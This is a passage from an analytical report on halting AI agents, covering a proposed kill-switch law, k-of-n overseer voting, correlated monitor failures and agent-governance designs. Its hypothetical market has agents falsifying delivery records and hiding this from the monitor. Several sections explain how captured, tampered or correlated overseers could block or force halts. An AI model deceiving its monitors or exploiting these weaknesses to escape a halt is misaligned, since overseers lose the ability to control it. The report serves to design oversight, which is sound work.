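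Two missing safeguards would help. An order could expire after a set period, such as a week, unless a judge renewed it. An order to stop a whole model could also require a judge's advance approval, except when lives were in immediate danger. Requiring several independent officials to approve a halt would offer similar protection but would make halts somewhat slower.

### Theft of the mechanism

An intruder who took over a model's shutdown mechanism could stop every service that relied on the model, or threaten to do so for a ransom. Having each company control its own mechanism limits this danger, because an intruder who broke into the department's computers would have no central switch to take over. But an intruder who broke into a large developer could still cause widespread damage.

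A thief might also impersonate the official. A developer's staff who received a convincing but false order would have to risk either delaying a real emergency response or cutting off millions of users by mistake. The bill includes no method for verifying that an order is genuine. It requires the department to publish standards for shutdowns, which could cover signed orders and a telephone number for checking them, but the standards would be voluntary.

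The key used to sign the orders would then also need protection, as DigiNotar's keys did. An agency that rarely issued orders could keep its key offline and require two people to activate it.

### Interruption of essential services

Gary Barlet, an executive at the security company Illumio, told ITPro that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt work "overnight". Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said smaller firms faced greater risk because they were more likely to depend on the same few models.

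The bill addresses this mostly at the rule-making stage. When writing the shutdown requirements, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version may be a good compromise if the fault is new, much as Cloudflare now returns to its last working configuration, but it would not help if it had the same fault.

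The section on emergency orders is weaker. It requires an order to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but does not mention the harm the order itself would cause. A shutdown could be proportionate to a serious cyberattack and still leave hospitals without supplies. The bill requires the company to notify users where practicable, but does not guarantee them time to prepare.

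Barlet and Guccione recommend that customers prepare for a shutdown by listing the processes that depend on each model, planning a fallback and using more than one supplier. These steps would work well if one small developer had to stop, but less well if a dominant one did. If three developers each handled a third of all requests and one shut down, each of the others would need 50% more capacity to replace it.

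Kiteworks, a software company that sells security products, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The company benefits from alarming results, but the figure suggests that federal rules for developers would leave much of the problem unsolved, because it lies with the firms that use agents. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act, which he introduced on 15 September, would address that problem more directly by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling agents.

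### One order, three cloud providers and two countries

Suppose the packaging market has grown to 2,000 agents. They run on two American cloud providers, A and B, and a Canadian one, C. Some agents use a model from an American developer that the AI Kill Switch Act covers. Others use a Canadian developer's model that the Act does not cover, and the rest use a public model that their owners run themselves.

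| Cloud provider | American model | Canadian model | Public model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (United States) | 600 | 100 | 200 | 900 |
| B (United States) | 400 | 50 | 150 | 600 |
| C (Canada) | 200 | 250 | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 1,200 | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |

The Secretary learns that agents using the American model are falsifying delivery records and hiding this from the market's monitor. Hiding an action is a covered incident, so she orders the American developer to shut down the model. The 1,200 agents that use it stop, including the 200 in Canada, because they depend on the developer's service wherever their own software runs. The other 800 agents continue, as do any of the 1,200 whose owners can quickly switch them to another model.

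The halt leaves many trades half finished. If 60% of buyers' agents and 60% of sellers' agents stop, and buyers choose sellers regardless of which model the seller uses, both agents still work in 16% of trading pairs, neither works in 36%, and only one works in the remaining 48%. A seller's agent might keep sending reminders to a hospital whose agent can no longer answer, then cancel the hospital's order. Every other business that uses the American model also loses access to it.

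If the law also let the Secretary give orders to cloud providers, she could order A and B to disconnect the market's agents. Those two orders would stop 1,500 agents. Together with the order to the developer, they would stop 1,700, leaving 300 on provider C that use the Canadian or public model. To stop those, she would need help from Canada's government or provider C. Owners might also move agents from A and B to C before the orders took effect, so more than 300 could still be running.

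The market operator could suspend all 2,000 agents from trading at once, without disconnecting the model's other customers. But the agents would still be running and could make deals through outside channels.

If only 40 agents were falsifying records, a much narrower halt might be enough. But the operator would know those agents by their market names, the developer by their account numbers, and the cloud providers by the machines they use. The Secretary would have to match these records before she could suspend the right 40. If that took a day and a full shutdown took ten minutes, she would have a strong reason to shut everything down, even though that would affect far more people. A registry that linked the records in advance would make a narrow halt practical, but it would also give an intruder a list of every agent and where to find it.

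Even with such a registry, 300 agents would still fall outside any order to the American companies. The AI Kill Switch Act authorises investigations abroad, but it does not provide for a joint halt with another government. American and Canadian officials would need to agree beforehand on what evidence each would accept, whom to contact at each company and who could let the agents restart.

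## Dividing the power to halt: what several overseers gain and cost

An agreement between American and Canadian officials on a joint halt would have to specify whether either government could order it alone or both had to consent. The same choice would arise in the packaging market if three overseers, such as the operator, a trade association and an outside regulator, shared the power to close it.

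### How many overseers someone would have to capture

Under a k-of-n rule, a halt needs votes from at least k of n overseers, so an attacker has to capture k of them to force an unwarranted halt. To block a warranted halt, the attacker has to capture n − k + 1, which leaves only k − 1 honest overseers to vote for it.

The number of overseers needed to force a halt, k, and the number needed to block one always add up to n + 1. If the total number of overseers, n, stays fixed, raising k by one reduces the number needed to block a halt by one.

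| Rule | Captures needed to force a halt | Captures needed to block a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Single overseer | 1 | 1 |
| One of three | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a large manufacturer has a 2% chance each year of capturing any given overseer, independently of the others. With a single overseer, it has a 2% chance of controlling every halt. Under a two-of-three rule, it has about a 0.12% chance of capturing the two it needs to either force or block a halt. Under a one-of-three rule, its chance of being able to force a halt rises to 5.9%. The figures for three overseers don't hold if one ministry appoints them all, because the manufacturer then needs to capture only the ministry.

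To prevent f captured overseers from either forcing or blocking a halt, k and n − k + 1 must each be at least f + 1. That requires at least 2f + 1 overseers, which means three for one captured overseer and five for two.

If the operator's software counts the votes, an intruder in that software could announce a halt that nobody voted for. To prevent this, the overseers could sign their votes and let each agent check the signatures before it stops. An attacker might also block a halt without capturing any overseers, by forcing enough of them offline that the vote can't pass.

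### Missed emergencies and wrongful halts

Honest overseers make mistakes too. Suppose each of the three misses 10% of emergencies and votes for a halt in 5% of harmless episodes, and their errors are independent. Under a two-of-three rule, the market stays open in an emergency if exactly two overseers miss it or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

The same calculation with 5% gives a wrongful halt in about 0.7% of harmless episodes. A one-of-three rule misses only 0.1% of emergencies, because all three overseers have to miss them, but any one overseer can halt the market by mistake, which happens in 14.3% of harmless episodes. A three-of-three rule almost never halts the market wrongly but misses 27.1% of emergencies. Only the two-of-three rule improves on a single overseer in both respects.

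Independence is a generous assumption, since the overseers may share a data feed, a supplier or a language model. Suppose there is a 3% chance that something makes all three miss an emergency together. If each overseer still misses 10% in total, it must miss a share r of the other emergencies, where

0.03 + 0.97r = 0.10,

so r is about 7.2%. A one-of-three rule then misses 0.03 + 0.97r³, or about 3.0%.

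| Rule | Missed emergencies, independent errors | Missed emergencies, 3% joint failure | Wrongful halts, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single overseer | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| One of three | 0.1% | 3.0% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 27.1% | 22.5% | 0.01% |

The one-of-three rule now misses about thirty times as many emergencies as before. Adding more overseers with the same weakness could not bring the miss rate below 3%. To do that, the market would have to remove the shared weakness, for example by giving one overseer its own source of data.

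Even 3% may be too low for AI overseers. It implies a correlation of about 0.28 between two overseers' misses, half the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading models. At 0.56, all three overseers would miss about 5.9% of emergencies together, and the one-of-three rule would miss almost as many as the two-of-three rule.

False alarms can also share a cause. If 1% of harmless episodes fooled all three overseers, and each overseer's total false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, the rate of wrongful halts under the three-of-three rule would rise from about 0.01% to 1%.

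The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the market has 100 suspicious episodes a year, ten of which are real emergencies. Compared with a two-of-three rule, a one-of-three rule would cause about 12 more wrongful halts a year. It would also catch 0.27 more emergencies if errors were independent, or 0.14 more with the joint failure. The one-of-three rule is therefore worth using only if a missed emergency does at least 45 times as much harm as a wrongful halt, or 87 times with the joint failure.

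That is a demanding condition for closing the whole market. But suspending one seller for an hour by mistake might cost $500, while letting a thief trade for that hour might cost $50,000. At those costs, it would make sense to let any overseer, acting alone, suspend a single agent.

### Waiting for the second vote

Suppose the overseers' response times are independent and exponential with a mean of 10 minutes, so the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same however long the market has already waited. With three overseers working at once, the first vote takes 10/3 minutes on average. Two overseers then remain, so the second vote takes another 10/2 minutes, and the third takes another 10. The expected waits are 3.3 minutes for one vote, 8.3 for two and 18.3 for three.

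Getting two votes from three overseers takes less time, on average, than getting one from a single overseer, because the market never has to wait for the slowest of the three. The wait would exceed half an hour 0.7% of the time when two of three votes are needed, compared with 5% for a single overseer and 14% when all three votes are needed.

These figures assume that all three overseers learn of the emergency at once, vote without conferring and agree that it is real. A five-minute call before the vote would add five minutes to every wait. The response times also might not be independent. When the nickel price rose sharply before dawn in London, the exchange's senior managers were asleep. Three overseers in the same time zone might also all be asleep when an emergency starts.

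An eight-minute wait would use up most of a ten-minute cascade. The market could instead let any one overseer pause trading for 15 minutes and require a second vote to extend the pause. The first vote would still take 3.3 minutes on average. If the emergency was real and both other overseers would eventually recognise it, the chance that neither voted before the pause ended would be 5%. The 14.3% rate of wrongful halts would apply to the short pauses, and the 0.7% rate to longer closures.

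A captured overseer could abuse this rule by ordering one pause after another, so the rule might allow each overseer only one unconfirmed pause a month. A pause would also have to cover the whole market, because orders can move to any part that stays open, as they could when New York's exchanges acted separately in 2010.

### What coordination costs teams of AI agents

If the overseers are AI agents that confer before they vote, conferring has a drawback. The best measurements come from agents that work together on a task, which is different from overseeing other agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, structure and task, and gives teams and single agents the same tools and total computing budget.

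In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program combines their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

| Structure | Extra reasoning turns | Trace-level error factor | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
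| Single agent | 0% | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The trace-level factor estimates, from the text the agents produced as they worked, how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as single agents. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor, which divides a team's failure rate by a single agent's, at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average completion rates in the table imply a factor of 1.18 for independent teams and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the others. Central checking seems to have prevented a lot of wasted work but few wrong final answers.

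Results also varied widely between tasks. Centralised teams did 81% better than single agents at financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news, but 50% worse at a planning game in which each step depended on the one before. Searching a market's records for collusion is probably more like the financial task, since several monitors can search at once. Deciding whether to halt may be more like the game, but nobody has tested either comparison.

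Discussion also becomes more expensive as teams grow. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents. It gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six, so doubling the size of a panel would nearly triple its deliberations. The number of turns varied widely between teams of the same size, and a panel that simply votes would avoid most of this cost.

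None of these teams had a dishonest orchestrator, so the study can't show what happens when someone captures the centre. Central structures are also vulnerable to faulty communication. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that deliberately corrupted messages between agents. Flat teams, where the correct information could still arrive by another route, completed 53% of their tasks, while hierarchical and sequential teams completed about 3%.

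### Can AI overseers agree?

Even honest agents with nothing at stake often fail to agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. It didn't matter which number they chose, as long as one of them had started with it. In 600 games without a saboteur, the groups succeeded 41.6% of the time. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of their games, and groups of sixteen in 33.3%.

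Most of the failed groups ran out of time, and few settled on a wrong number. If a halt required agreement, a group that ran out of time would leave the market open. Suspicion also lowered the success rate. The larger of the two models succeeded 75.4% of the time when its instructions did not mention saboteurs and 59.1% when they warned that there might be some, although there were none.

A simple program can help agents agree despite saboteurs. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and some saboteurs. Before an agent made each new proposal, a filter removed the highest and lowest numbers it had received, as many from each end as there were saboteurs. If five overseers rated a danger at 20, 22, 24, 25 and 100, and one of them might be dishonest, the filter would drop the 20 and the 100. With two saboteurs and no filter, the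 groups agreed in zero to eight of ten games, depending on how much randomness the model's settings allowed. With the filter, they agreed in all ten at every setting. But these saboteurs proposed extreme numbers, and a subtler one could escape the filter by staying within the honest range.

Both studies used small models that are far behind the best current ones. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested newer models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude families. Each agent knew one private fact about a company's workload, and the group had to work out how many staff to hire. A run counted as a success if the agents' final answers were close to one another and their median was close to the correct answer. When the agents only had to combine their facts and could explain their answers, they succeeded in 91.7% of runs. When they could exchange only numbers, they succeeded in 3.3%.

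A harder version included two descriptions of the same contract and a contract that a client had cancelled. Success fell to 38.3%, even with explanations, and varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet succeeded in all 40 of its runs, while the strongest GPT-5.6 model succeeded in 5. The median answer was correct in 68.3% of all these runs, so a rule that took the median would have worked much more often than one that also required the agents to agree. This supports counting votes over seeking consensus.

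Votes are useful only if the overseers check the facts for themselves. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents with different owners worked or negotiated together, and found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they trusted a peer's account of what a document said. If the second overseer in the packaging market relied on the first one's summary of the evidence, its vote would add almost nothing. The market's rules could require each overseer to retrieve the records itself before its vote counted.

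### Records that different firms hold

Retrieving the records may be the hardest part. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents verify new customers' identities and credit histories. Logging every step would be impractically expensive, and even if the bank paid for it, the data would be spread across companies that don't share it.

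When a hospital's agent orders sterile film in the packaging market, the hospital holds the agent's instructions, the model's developer may hold the agent's reasoning, the operator holds the bids and a bank holds the payment record. If each of three overseers could see only one of these records, they couldn't check each other's judgments against the same evidence, and all three could miss a fraud that was detectable only by comparing the bid with the payment. Pooling the records would solve this but make every overseer depend on whoever ran the pool. To detect later changes, each overseer could keep its own cryptographic fingerprints of the pool, as monitors of public certificate logs can.

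Several overseers also cost more than one. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic's filters for harmful output once added 23% to its computing costs. The company cut this to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a thorough one only on what the first check flagged. Three overseers that each ran the original filters would add 69%, while three with the newer system would add about 3%. Sharing the lightweight check could save more, but anything it missed would escape all three overseers, which is the joint failure that the extra overseers were meant to prevent.

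Srikumar and Nguyen recommend a common format for agents' records, covering which model an agent called, which tools it used and which data it accessed. They also recommend building in limits on who can see the records and for how long. A common format would make it easier to add an overseer, since each firm would have to prepare its records only once.

### Separate powers in AgentCity

A k-of-n rule gives every overseer the same power, but a market can give each body a different power. In the AgentCity design, for example, agents make the rules for each job, software carries out the work within those rules, and people judge what went wrong.

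A proposed rule needs at least five sponsors and a vote in which 60% of the agents take part. Software then checks it against a constitution that only people can amend. While the agents work, a program called the Guardian compares each agent's behaviour with its usual pattern and freezes the job if the difference is too great. A human panel decides whether to lift the freeze and whether to punish the agent's owner.

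This arrangement is fast because the Guardian can order a freeze without anyone's consent, but the Guardian cannot keep the freeze in place against the panel's wishes. However, no other body shares the Guardian's function, so none can outvote it. If someone tampered with the Guardian, it could repeatedly freeze honest agents' work, and the panel could only undo each freeze afterwards.

The panel uses a k-of-n rule. It must have at least five members (2f + 1, where f is two captured members), and *AgentCity* recommends seven. Members can't judge cases that involve their own agents, and a two-thirds vote can take away a member's deposit. *AgentCity* calculates that bribing the panel would cost 67–80% of the project's value, because a briber would have to cover the deposits of two-thirds of the members. If a simple majority can decide a case, bribing three of five members would cost only 60%.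 A rival might also gain more from stopping the project than the project is worth.

AgentCity also relies on four built-in "clerk" agents, which register identities, run debates, supply evidence and turn approved rules into code. They cannot vote, but the design assumes they are trustworthy and leaves attacks on them to later work. A captured registrar could keep honest agents out of every vote, so it remains a single point of failure despite the division of power into three branches.

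The separation is also expensive. Under the default settings, the system would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700 for governance rewards, insurance and transaction costs. *AgentCity* expects people to adjust the settings until income matches spending.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a longer working paper by one of AgentCity's designers, goes too far in claiming that placing overseers and the agents they oversee in different institutions prevents capture. Packaging manufacturers could lobby a separate institution as easily as they could lobby the operator, and would have the same reasons to. The author works for the NetX Foundation and builds his design around the NETX token, so he has an interest in its adoption.

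### When k + 1 overseers are enough

Peer oversight instead gives several agents overlapping power to prevent the same harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* calls an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point before it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A system has k-oversight if every possible harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

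The paper's main example has six factories and three lakes. The factories take turns to dump one load of pollutant each into one of the two lakes they border. Four factories border each lake, and a lake's fish die only if all four dump there. Suppose one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either agent can put one load into each lake. The other can then add at most two more to any lake, so no lake gets more than three and the fish survive. Each agent could therefore have prevented any deaths on its own, so the system has two-oversight.

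With three agents controlling two factories each, the guarantee is still only two-oversight, so the third agent adds nothing to it. The paper proves more generally that if any division of control gives k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. It also proves that a computer can efficiently find such a division or show that none exists.

The definition provides a defence against k colluding agents because, if k + 1 agents could each have prevented a harm and only k are dishonest, at least one honest agent had the chance to stop it.

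When applied to halts, this protection covers one kind of harm at a time. Suppose three overseers vote in turn during a real emergency. Under a one-of-three rule, each can close the market alone, so the system has three-oversight and withstands two captured overseers. Under a two-of-three rule, no overseer can guarantee a halt at the start of the vote, and if all three vote against it, none is responsible in the paper's sense. The reverse holds for wrongful halts, which any overseer can prevent under a three-of-three rule but none can be sure of preventing under a one-of-three rule.

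The number of overseers a market needs therefore depends on the protection it wants. To withstand f dishonest overseers, it needs:

- f + 1, if it wants to prevent only missed emergencies or only wrongful halts
- 2f + 1, if it wants to prevent both and has a reliable way to count votes
- 3f + 1, if the overseers must reach exact agreement by messaging one another, according to the classical result that Anand and Pappas cite.

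For one dishonest overseer, that means two, three or four overseers.

The theorems also assume that agents act one at a time, knowing what has already happened, and that the designer can list every harmful outcome in advance. A market may not meet these assumptions. In the packaging market, thousands of agents act at once, and nobody can list every way they might cause harm. The defence against collusion also requires the honest agent to recognise its chance and take it. An overseer that misses 10% of emergencies will sometimes fail to do so, and the agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied never checked one another's facts.

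### Six criteria for centralising governance

Arithmetic and theorems leave out politics. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of international organisations to ask whether the world needs a single body to govern AI. They were writing about agreements between states, but their six criteria also apply to the packaging market:

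- **Political power.** A central body can have more authority over its members. A single overseer could discipline a manufacturer that a small trade association could not afford to lose.
- **Efficiency and participation.** One body avoids duplicated work, and small members can take part more easily when they have only one set of meetings to attend. A small box maker could follow one rulebook but probably not five.
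- **Slowness and brittleness.** A large central institution can be slow to adapt, and its failure affects everyone. This is the main argument against a single overseer, although an operator that has to consult nobody can act faster than any panel.
- **Breadth and depth.** Strict rules discourage members from joining, while rules that everyone accepts may achieve little. If the market required expensive safety tests, some sellers would trade elsewhere, out of the overseer's sight.
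- **Forum shopping.** When there are several bodies, members can choose the one that suits them. A seller might pick the most lenient association, but an honest seller could also escape a biased one.
- **Policy coordination.** A central body can stop rules from conflicting, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate well enough by themselves.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp count the first two criteria in favour of centralisation and the next two against it. The effect of the last two depends on the institution's design. They warn that locking in a bad central body could be worse than leaving governance fragmented. A market could reduce that risk by centralising one function at a time, starting with the easiest to reverse. For example, pooling records under a one-year contract would be much easier to undo than giving one company the only registry.

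### Matching the form to the function

The table applies these results to the packaging market, assuming three overseers that use different data and have different paymasters.

| Function | Suitable form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Registering agents | Federated, with each registry vouching only for its own members | A breach exposes one group of agents, and each registry can quickly withdraw its own entries |
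| Collecting records | Centralised, with every overseer keeping fingerprints of the pool | Collusion and cascades may be visible only in the combined records |
| Judging the evidence | Distributed among overseers that use different methods and retrieve the records themselves | Extra judges add little if they share a model, a first check or one another's summaries |
| Setting rules | Federated, with common minimum rules | Delay does little harm here, and common rules limit the search for a lenient association |
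| Suspending one agent | Distributed, with any one overseer able to act, subject to quick review | Missing a thief can cost far more than a short suspension by mistake |
| Pausing the market for 15 minutes | Distributed, with any one overseer able to act | The first of three votes arrives in 3.3 minutes on average, and the pause ends by itself |
| Keeping the market closed | Distributed, with two of three votes required | One captured overseer can neither force a long closure nor block one |
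| Hearing appeals | Centralised, in a body that cannot order halts | Similar cases get similar answers, and nobody reviews their own decision |
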